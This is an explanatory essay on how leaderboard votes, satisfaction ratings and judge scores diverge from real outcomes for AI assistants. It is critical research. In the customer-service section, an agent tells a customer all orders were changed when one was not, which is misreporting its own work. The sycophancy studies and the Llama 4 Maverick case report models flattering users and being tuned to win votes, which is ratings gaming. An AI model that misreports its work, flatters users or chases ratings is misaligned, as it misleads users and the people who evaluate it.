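Several models share sixth place because Arena ranks one model below another only when their margins of error don't overlap. The two that fell furthest are small, cheap models. They had been level with much larger ones partly because of how their answers looked.

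Style control estimates the effect of style from past votes, and it can overcorrect. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and more likely to be right, so a model that shows its reasoning may lose some of the score it gained by being correct. LMSYS acknowledges this and planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. Style control can also undercorrect, because it adjusts only for listed features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone, after the operators noticed that newer models were becoming more expressive. Developers seeking votes can still use features that the operators haven't yet listed.

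### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025. In the launch text, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Meta advertised one of them, Maverick, by citing a leaderboard rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version entered the leaderboard in second place, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the platform that first appeared later that month. But the model that people could download was different.

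After users complained, the operators released more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often contained emoticons. In a statement that Willison quotes, the operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference. They changed their policy and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AI News.

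Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". However, readers couldn't tell from the leaderboard that the score belonged to a model that wasn't available to download.

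The experimental version of Maverick earned the 1417, so the score would have misled anyone who chose the public version because of it, even if votes measured usefulness perfectly. The public version's lower rank is also good evidence that tuning a model for conversation can win many votes. It is unknown whether the tuning made the answers less accurate, because the leaderboard's operators published users' preferences but did not check both versions' answers against the facts. People may have found the experimental version more pleasant to talk to, much as Meta's users sent more hearts to the chatbot it had trained to earn them.

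### Private testing before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers prepare for the leaderboard. Arena let companies enter unreleased models under code names, collect votes and decide which one to make public. From January to March 2025, the researchers sampled contests on the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all before the launch of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Including variants on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker.

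A company that tests many variants and publishes the best score can benefit both from lucky votes and from real differences in how well the variants win votes. Singh and colleagues simulated both. With 20 variants that differed in strength, the best score was about 50 points above the average. Their first estimate was larger, around 100 points from 10 variants, and a summary in the revised paper still gives that figure. With 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, where only luck could separate their scores, their formula gave a gain of 17.7 points.

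Arena's operators published a rebuttal, and their statistical argument is good. They estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and pointed out that it fades as new votes arrive. The formula that produced 17.7 is an approximation that overestimates the gain. The exact average for the best of 50 such scores is about 14, which is closer to Arena's figure. Arena also objected that the larger gains depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen.

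Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped. With about 20 points of uncertainty on each score, identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a company that is allowed to keep the higher score still benefits from this random variation.

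Most of the larger gain should last as new votes come in. A 50-point advantage from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between their scores. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck would account for only about 6% of the variance, so by the shrinkage formula for noisy proxies the winner should keep about 47 of its 50 points. Arena regards this as the system working well, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." That holds if the best model is the one voters prefer. If some variants win votes with longer answers or a warmer tone, private testing selects for those qualities too, and collecting more votes will not remove their advantage.

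After the dispute, Arena said it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 more votes came in, whenever a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. This corrects for luck but leaves the other advantage in place. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to do more, including limiting private variants and publishing every score.

The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test this way. Arena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could take part, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought their model was appearing in too few contests.

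### Training on leaderboard data

Companies with many models on the site also collect more of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. To test how much such data helps a model, they trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena contests. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects.

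| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU fell slightly. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the result doesn't establish a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had relied on a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard scores and Arena's rankings. That correlation is a reasonable basis for comparing ordinary models, but training on Arena data could change it. The MMLU score also doesn't show whether the trained copies became more useful for the open-ended tasks that people bring to a chatbot. At the least, training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's results on Arena's questions without improving its general knowledge.

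Old ratings can also mislead, because a retired model keeps a rating earned on an earlier mix of questions. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing in contests, usually without an announcement. Meanwhile, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. When the researchers simulated four models and retired one halfway through such a change, the final ranking of all four came out differently.

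### The case for the leaderboard in 2026

Arena still avoids several weaknesses of ordinary user ratings. Voters don't know which models they are judging, so a brand's reputation can't influence their votes. The site chooses which models each voter compares, so no model is judged by a friendlier audience. When people leave without voting, their judgments are missing from the data, but they are missing for both models in the pair.

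The questions are also harder to prepare for than a fixed test. Chiang and colleagues found about 600 topic clusters, the largest of which made up only 1% of the questions. But Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions their models received in December 2024 came back word for word in January. By August 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News Agency's *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026). With so many votes, the site can detect differences that would be too expensive to measure with a panel of experts. Millions of blind votes are relevant evidence for someone choosing a general chat assistant, and if the purpose is conversation, users' preferences are part of the outcome.

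The operators' incentives have changed since the site was a university project. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It earns money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, and had reached annualised sales of over $30 million within four months. It says it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it also ranks. A company that depends on developers for income has less reason to impose the limits on private testing that its critics want, though this doesn't show that developers can buy a better ranking.

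In 2026, Arena also added a separate factuality score to its text and search leaderboards, Mehr News Agency reports. The score comes from extracting the checkable claims in an answer and verifying them. Readers can see whether a popular model is also accurate, at least for claims that someone can look up. The score doesn't cover outcomes such as whether a voter's code ran or her refund arrived.

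## Customer-service agents: satisfied users and failed tasks

A shop can check what happened after a chat because its database records every payment and every change to an order. In the GAUGE study, Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon used such records to test whether AI agents had done what the customer asked in conversations that people found satisfying. The agents were language models that could use software tools, for example to look up an order or rebook a flight.

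### Simulated customers and a database check

The conversations come from τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. A second language model plays the customer. It receives a request and the facts the customer would know, and reveals them gradually as the agent asks. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state. For airline tasks, it also checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information. For some retail tasks, a language model judges further requirements, but its verdict changed the result in under 5% of the cases it judged.

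In one retail task, a simulated customer named Yusuf Rossi wants all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, small, V-neck and polyester. The agent made 12 of 13 tool calls correctly and told him that both modifications were complete, but it had left one order unchanged. He ended the chat satisfied. Human raters gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7 and an LLM judge gave it 7, but the database check recorded a failure.

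Bodhwani and colleagues ran 14 models from six companies, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. They kept the 25 configurations that produced usable results, which gave them about 3,700 conversations. A separate set of 720 conversations used 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which the researchers had deliberately impaired.

### The panel's ratings and the base rate

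Three people rated 150 conversations without knowing which agent they were reading or whether it had succeeded. They saw only the messages between agent and customer. Forty conversations averaged 5 or more out of 7, which the researchers counted as satisfied. The task had failed in 23 of those 40 (57.5%).

Conversations that satisfied the panel failed about as often as those that didn't. Of the 40 that satisfied it, 23 failed (57.5%), compared with 63 of the other 110 (57.3%). Overall, 86 of the 150 conversations failed (57.3%), so knowing the panel's verdict didn't help predict the result.

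The three raters agreed closely with one another, so careless rating doesn't explain the result. They also scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return. Depending on the measure, between 56% and 64% of the conversations that scored well had failed. However, with only 40 satisfied conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 71%, so the ratings might carry some information that this sample was too small to detect.

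### A judge that sees what the agent did

The researchers also had language models rate the conversations in two ways. One model played an ordinary shopper and saw only the messages. The other played an operations supervisor, saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and scored whether the agent had followed company policy and completed the task.

| Rater | Conversations | Failure rate when satisfied | Failure rate overall |
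|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper | 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as supervisor | 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper | All from the 25 agents | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model as supervisor | All from the 25 agents | 20.0% | 40.2% |

Across the 25 agents, a good score from the supervisor halved the risk of failure, from 40.2% to 20.0%. That 20.0% can't be compared directly with the human panel's 57.5%, because the two figures come from different conversations. The panel's 150 seem to come from the 12 versions of Sonnet, where failures were more common. On what appear to be the same 150 conversations, the supervisor's approval lowered the failure rate by only about a sixth. The supervisor still did better than the panel. Its advantage probably came from seeing the tool calls, since the shopper was also a language model and did no better than the panel.

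### An agent that stops halfway

The crippled versions of Sonnet had the same instructions and tools as the others, but ran under tight limits on message length, steps or errors. The panel gave three of the four crippled versions its lowest average ratings.

The fourth could take only six steps, so its conversations stopped before it had changed anything in the database. It completed none of its tasks, yet the panel gave it 4.64 out of 7, the second-highest average of the 12 versions. Its polite exchanges about orders read well until they stopped, so the fault was harder to notice than a message that breaks off mid-sentence. The supervisor gave it 2.70 and gave every working version at least 4.07. The panel's averages are rough because each covers only about a dozen conversations.

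Simply recording whether each conversation ended normally would have caught this agent, and it ranked the 12 versions slightly better than the supervisor did. But 96.5% of the failures among the 25 agents ended normally, as the T-shirt conversation did, so the same check would miss nearly all of them.

### Ranking the 25 agents

The supervisor was much more dependable for comparing agents' average performance, which is what a company needs to know when choosing one. Its average scores put the 25 agents in almost the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. When the test was repeated with a different model playing the customers, the correlation was 0.93.

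However, the agents' success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, so many of the comparisons were easy. Among pairs more than ten percentage points apart, the supervisor ranked the worse agent higher in 0.9% of cases. Among the 87 closer pairs, it did so in 27 (31%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This month's version of a company's agent will often be within ten points of last month's.

Some of that 31% may be due to error in the success rates, which have standard errors of three to six points, so the agent with the higher measured rate in a close pair may not be the better one. Bodhwani and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because their different raters got different pairs wrong. But they also say that averaging four judges failed to reduce the errors because the judges got the same pairs wrong.

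Satisfaction ratings were also better at ranking agents than at sorting conversations. The model that played a shopper rated the worse agent higher in only about 10% of the widely separated pairs. But it rated one version of Qwen3-32B, which succeeded at 37% of its tasks, slightly higher than GPT-5.4, which succeeded at 77%.

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend periodically auditing the judge against the database, and trusting it between audits only for the kinds of comparison where the audit showed that it works. A new audit is needed when the judge, the simulated customers or the range of candidates changes, or when the candidates are close in performance.

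They also tried adjusting the judge's scores based on how people had rated each type of customer, which raised the correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80. But on a customer type that they had left out of the calculation, the correlation fell to 0.68, lower than with no adjustment. Letting the judge skip pairs that it scored almost equally reduced its error rate to 14.8% on the close pairs it still ranked, but those were fewer than half of all the close pairs.

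### How far the result extends

The ratings came from a panel rather than from customers. A real customer knows what she asked for and loses something if she doesn't get it. The panel's written instructions also steered it away from the outcome by telling it to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". Asking whether the problem was solved might work better, but the panel's helpfulness ratings were as uninformative as its satisfaction ratings, and real customers, like the panel, can't see the database.

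The customers' personalities also affected the ratings. The simulations used six types, including cooperative, impatient and anxious customers. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious customers and with sceptical ones who haggled, but the shopper model's satisfaction scores for the two differed by 1.2 points out of seven.

When the researchers changed the model that played the customers, keeping the agent and tasks the same, the agent's success rate fell from 32% to 21%. Among conversations that satisfied the shopper, the share that failed rose from 52.9% to 69.8%. The overall failure rates were 68% and 79%, so satisfying conversations failed less often than average under both simulators. Bodhwani and colleagues nevertheless present the two high shares as confirmation that satisfaction doesn't track success. The study has a similar problem with mathematics tutoring. People gave high ratings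 to 31 tutoring conversations, and 12 of those (38.7%) contained a wrong answer. The researchers compare this share with a fixed ceiling of 20%, but the useful comparison is with the error rate of all the tutoring conversations.

The researchers also chose the panel's sample to contain set numbers of successes and failures, so the 57.5% can't be an estimate of how often real shops fail their satisfied customers. The study is good evidence of a gap between how a conversation feels and what it achieves, at least for readers of transcripts. It isn't evidence of drift, because nobody trained the agents on these ratings or followed them over time.

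### Judge scores and sales

In the matchmaking study, an LLM judge's overall mark had a correlation of 0.27 with sales. Of the 60 conversations that Chen and colleagues scored, 25 (42%) had led to a payment, compared with 319 (0.5%) of the platform's 59,316 logged conversations.

Pacing, the consultant's sense of when to press on and when to wait, was one of the better predictors of sales, with a correlation of 0.35. The researchers raised its share of the overall mark from 20% to 40% and dropped memory, which had counted for 10%. The correlation between the overall mark and sales then rose to 0.35. They also fitted the weights on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. The average correlation with sales was 0.29 using the fitted weights and 0.18 using equal weights, but each test had only 15 conversations, and the results varied so widely that the improvement could be chance.

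Pacing is hard to judge when a company scores its agent one reply at a time. When Chen and colleagues compared the platform's AI agent with human consultants at 50 points in past conversations, the AI's next message won 19 times and lost 19 times. But in 6 of 10 whole conversations, the AI kept selling after the parent had refused at least three times.

A sale is also a poor measure of whether the customer benefited. Payment is the outcome the platform wants, but it is at best a proxy for whether a parent found a match. In half of the successful conversations the researchers examined, trust broke down after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund.

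### Containment, deflection and resolution

Few companies check the outcome of every conversation. They tend to report one of three rates, and their definitions vary:

- The containment rate is the share of an agent's conversations that end without reaching a human employee.
- The deflection rate is the share of contacts that employees would otherwise have handled and that never reach them. It requires an estimate of what customers would have done without the agent.
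- The resolution rate is the share of conversations that solve the customer's problem. It depends on who decides that the problem is solved, and how.

A customer who gives up and closes the window without reaching an employee raises the containment rate. She also raises the deflection rate, unless the company links the chat to the phone call she makes an hour later. To calculate the resolution rate, the company has to decide whether to count her silence as a resolution. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), a study of text-based contact centres, points out that customers can abandon a queue silently, and the company can't easily tell a customer who has left from one who is slow to reply.

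Researchers have used opposite rules to score conversations that people quietly abandon. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a rubric that counts a customer's experience as good if she shows no dissatisfaction at the end of the call, even if she has quietly given up. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), which studies a crisis text line, counts a conversation as unsuccessful if the person in crisis leaves partway through.

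The choice of measure can matter more than the quality of the agent. Suppose 1,000 people use a shop's refund assistant. It solves the problem for 400 of them and passes 250 to employees. Another 150 leave satisfied because it promised them refunds that never arrive, and 200 give up. Without the assistant, 900 would have contacted an employee.

| Rate | How an abandoned chat counts | Calculation | Result |
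|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | As a success | 750 of 1,000 | 75% |
| Deflection | As a contact avoided | 650 of 900 | 72% |
| Resolution, silence means solved | As a success | 750 of 1,000 | 75% |
| Resolution, abandoned chats left out | Not at all | 550 of 800 | 69% |
| Resolution, customer's word | As a failure | 550 of 1,000 | 55% |
| Resolution, payment records | As a failure | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |

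The company could truthfully advertise a resolution rate of either 75% or 40%. If it made the assistant so tiresome that another 100 people gave up before reaching an employee, containment would rise to 85%.

Developers can build the same preference into their tests before launch. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), an LLM judge screened versions of a card-management agent for unnecessary transfers to human support. Used alone, that test misses cases where the agent should have transferred a customer but didn't. The researchers also measured customer satisfaction once the agent was live.

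### Evidence from live deployments

Independent evidence is thin. Small (2026), in *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots*, reports a Qualtrics survey in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, four times the rate for AI in general. The survey relied on users' own judgements, so it left out failures they hadn't noticed. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites call-centre research which found that voice AI could reduce complaints, but that speech-recognition failures increased complaints and demand for human staff.

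Companies have published more detailed results about their own agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes A/B tests of five agents at the bank Nubank. The bank asked customers after a conversation how likely they were to recommend the service, then subtracted the percentage of detractors from the percentage of promoters. For questions about card delivery, this score rose by 37 points over earlier versions of the agent. The self-service rate, which the bank defines as the share of support needs resolved without a human, rose by 29 percentage points.

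Gupta and colleagues warn that an agent can improve its satisfaction score by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to employees. That can't easily explain the gains in card delivery, because the agent was handing over fewer customers than before. The agent's score came within 10 points of the human experts' score, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the experts were dealing with the customers the agent had handed over.

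At Nubank, agent versions that LLM judges rated higher before launch also earned higher satisfaction scores from customers. This is compatible with GAUGE, where language models predicted the panel's satisfaction with correlations above 0.8. But GAUGE found that satisfaction disagreed with task success, and Nubank's card-delivery results can't be checked for the same problem because they don't include how many cards arrived.

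In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) come closer to checking the outcome. Their employer, T-Tech, replaced a scripted bot with a new agent to answer questions about a referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. The bot and the agent each handled about 17,500 conversations in an eight-day A/B test.

| | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
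| Conversations closed without an employee | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The first row is a containment rate, and Stoianov and colleagues say that closing a conversation doesn't necessarily mean resolving it. The other two rows make the improvement credible. If the agent had been driving people away without helping them, more of them should have come back. If repeat contact was equally common whether or not an employee had been involved, the share of conversations that the bot closed and that led to no further contact rose from about 42% to 57%, nearly as large as the headline gain.

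Some customers who gave up for good would still count as successes. The expert reviewers looked for errors in what the agent told people, which doesn't establish whether a bonus arrived. The agent could only look things up, so the results don't show how it would do if it could issue payments.

Before that test, the researchers had trained another version to answer more like the company's own support staff. An LLM judge calibrated against human preferences chose this version's answers over the eventual winner's in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. But in a nine-day trial with live customers, this version closed 78.6% of conversations without an employee, against 84.4% for the winner, and experts found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, against 0.9% for the winner.

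## Experiments on advice, writing and learning

Researchers need experiments to learn whether someone handled a quarrel well or understood a maths lesson, because no database records these outcomes the way a shop records refunds. They have to give people an assistant, ask what they think of it and then measure how well they did.

### Advice after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested eleven leading AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their side of a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the writer in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

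The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, and registered their analysis plans in advance. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a single reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic version of this chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

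Participants rated how far they had been in the right, how willing they were to make amends and what they thought of the advice. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic advice compared with advice that disapproved of the user's actions:

| Effect in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
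| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The advice that left people less willing to apologise also got better ratings, and a company comparing the two versions by ratings or expected return visits would choose the sycophantic one.

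The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew far more about the situation than any reply could tell them. That experiment is probably the better guide to ordinary use, but its outcome is harder to interpret. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some participants may have had little to apologise for.

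Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because readers often took replies meant to be neutral as endorsement. The experiments therefore measure the difference between endorsement and disapproval. They can't show how much of that difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite, or whether people would have done better without any advice.

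The main outcome was what participants intended to do, and the researchers didn't follow them to see whether they apologised or whether the relationship recovered. The closest measure of behaviour was the messages participants wrote to the other person. After disapproving advice, 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. But this analysis was exploratory, and it is easier to write an apology for an experiment than to make one in person.

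*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science* responding to the study, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link between how developers align a model and how people behave afterwards. This slightly overstates the result, because the experiments did not measure behaviour outside the experimental setting. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examined longer use and found the effect its title describes, which is closer to a lasting consequence.

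### Low trust doesn't prevent influence

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the replies were the same. People who thought they were reading an AI's advice rated its quality 0.64 points lower and its integrity 1.09 points lower, but sycophancy influenced their judgement just as much.

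*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label and found that labels changed how users perceived the AI but not how much it influenced them. These results suggest that users can distrust an assistant and still be swayed by it, so a drop in trust ratings after a company adds a warning may not mean that users have become more careful.

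Asking people whether an assistant flattered them is not much use either. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites other recent work which found that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy.

### Four versions of one assistant

A company pursuing ratings would have a reason to flatter users without limit if more flattery always raised approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and the baseline had no added instructions about its manner. The other two had instructions to agree with and reassure the user, one mildly and the other even at the expense of the facts.

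They tested all four on published benchmarks and then in two studies with different participants. In one, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated the assistant. In the other, 198 people wrote two emails, asked the assistant for feedback and revised their drafts.

| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
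|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to neutral knowledge questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct answers after repeated pushback | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Respect rating, relative to objective (five-point scale) | 0 | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction rating, relative to objective (five-point scale) | 0 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Average gain in email score after feedback (out of 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

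The objective version kept its correct answers most often and got the lowest ratings. However, the baseline's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version, even though its accuracy under pressure was 60%, compared with 9% for the strongly sycophantic version.

The objective version, which was built to disagree, received lower ratings than the baseline, but extra flattery did not raise ratings. A team that started from this baseline and pursued these ratings would therefore have no reason to make the assistant more sycophantic, and it would have a reason not to make it less so. Ratings could thus preserve a model's existing sycophancy without increasing it.

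The baseline was already agreeable. On one set of two-choice survey questions, it sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Its average satisfaction rating was 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the study could also easily have missed a quarter-point gain. A company's A/B test covers far more users, so it can detect much smaller differences, and the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 won its A/B tests.

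The ratings may also reflect the objective version's style. It was instructed to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers brief and not soften corrections so much that they became unclear. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from endorsement. Warmth had little effect on ratings and endorsement had a clear effect, so agreement probably matters in its own right. But a warm style isn't the same as tactful criticism, so a more tactful objective version might still have lost less approval.

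The accuracy figures come from benchmark questions with known answers. The policy discussions had no known answers, so participants weren't choosing falsehood over truth. The closest thing to a consequence for participants was a change in their confidence. They became less sure of their opinion in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the baseline. This could be a benefit if they had been overconfident, but the study can't show whether they were. The overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.

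### Why the emails came out equally good

All four groups improved their emails, and the final drafts' scores from an LLM grader did not differ significantly. But people who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline.

This result only loosely limits the possible harm from sycophancy in a simple task. After adjusting for the first drafts, Naveed and Fain estimate the objective version's advantage over the baseline at 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The average gain from feedback was only 0.30 points, so the objective version's advantage could still be more than half as large as that gain.

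The experiment's design may also have narrowed the differences between versions. Every version, including the strongly sycophantic one, received the same extra instructions to point out problems with grammar, tone and missing information, so any version that followed them had to criticise the draft. A complaint about the wrong headphones is also easy to write, so flattery may not have made it much worse.

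Sycophancy should do more damage where success depends on noticing a mistake. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. The harm therefore seems to depend on the task, so a company that finds sycophancy didn't make its users' emails worse can't assume it is harmless when they ask medical questions.

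### Thumbs on conversations with Claude

Participants in these experiments discussed what the researchers asked them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what people choose to bring to an assistant, using conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

One study used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

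The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk in any of the three categories had a higher share of thumbs up than the sample as a whole.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations where the harm appeared to have happened already. Some users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted for them, for example to a partner or relative. Conversations with signs of this kind of harm had a much lower share of thumbs up than average, but conversations where users seemed to have adopted a false belief still had a higher share than average.

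This fits the idea that ratings reflect harm only once the user discovers it. People quickly find out when a message they sent has started an argument, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy against her has no reason to complain about the assistant that confirmed her belief.

But part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified harm, which they could see only if the user mentioned it in the conversation. The signs of a regretted action included remarks such as "you made me do stupid things", and people who write that rarely press thumbs up. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". The method therefore tended to select unhappy users for regretted actions and grateful users for false beliefs.

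It also misses anyone who regrets a message the next day and never returns to the conversation. They may have pressed thumbs up before sending the message, and would count as a satisfied user. Ratings could therefore reflect harmful advice less reliably than the low scores for regretted actions suggest.

The data are observational, so they can't show that the risky replies caused the higher ratings. A person in distress may be grateful for any attention and might have rated a more careful answer just as highly. Each rating also applies to the whole conversation rather than to a single reply. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and that the sample probably contains too many very good and very bad conversations.

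### A possible drift in the thumbs

Of these studies, only this one covers a long enough period to look for drift. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk increased over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. These conversations had more thumbs up than others. If they became more common, the average rating could rise while the advice got worse.

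The effect on the average would be small. Suppose 75% of ordinary rated conversations get a thumbs up, compared with 85% of risky ones. If the share of risky conversations rises from 3% to 8%, the overall rate goes up by half a percentage point, which a company could mistake for a modest improvement.

Sharma and colleagues can't say whether Claude changed or its users did. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual and also appeared within individual topics. Another possibility is that better models gave people fewer simple failures to complain about, so emotional conversations made up more of the ratings. In that case, users' choices about which conversations to rate would have changed the mix behind the average, even if the conversations had stayed the same.

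The researchers also tested whether the same preference carries over into training. They used 360 invented prompts, designed to elicit risky replies, and a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the riskier reply higher and did not reliably discourage such replies. The prompts weren't typical of real use, so the test shows a weakness in the reward model but not how often it matters.

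### A writing assistant that asks for a plan

An assistant can also lose approval by making people put in effort. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested this at Microsoft Research with 297 American workers who wrote two professional briefs with a chatbot's help, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working.

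For the first brief, about half the participants used a chatbot that asked for a plan before writing anything. It showed them editable fields for the intended reader, message and scope, then options for breaking the task into parts. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, as everyone did for the second brief. Three days later, the researchers asked participants what each brief had been about.

| | Planning version first | Ordinary chatbot throughout |
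|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 28 min | 16 min |
| Time on the second brief | 11 min | 11 min |
| Reported workload, first brief (out of 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Reported workload, second brief (out of 10) | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Recalled the first topic | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled the second topic | 54% | 38% |

After the researchers removed the formatting, an LLM judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4. The planning group scored 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 points higher on the second. Yet its members rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control of it.

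The gains in quality are small, between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. Human raters scored 107 of the briefs and found a larger advantage of about 0.4 points, but they saw the briefs with headings and other formatting, which the planning version encouraged. The LLM judge agreed only moderately with the human raters. Both sets of scores suggest that quality improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

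The participants may have had good reason to rate the planning version lower. They spent over 11 more minutes on the first brief for an improvement that most readers might not notice. Someone who wanted an adequate brief quickly could reasonably find that version less helpful. The rating may reflect this extra time and effort, which the essay score leaves out.

The second brief is better evidence that the rating did not capture a benefit of planning. The planning group worked without the extra help and took no more time than the others, but still wrote slightly better briefs. Their prompts also scored higher for clarity and structure, at 14.4 out of 39 compared with 11.1. They had rated the AI's helpfulness before this benefit appeared. A company that chose between the versions by that rating would have dropped the planning step.

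### What the recall test can establish

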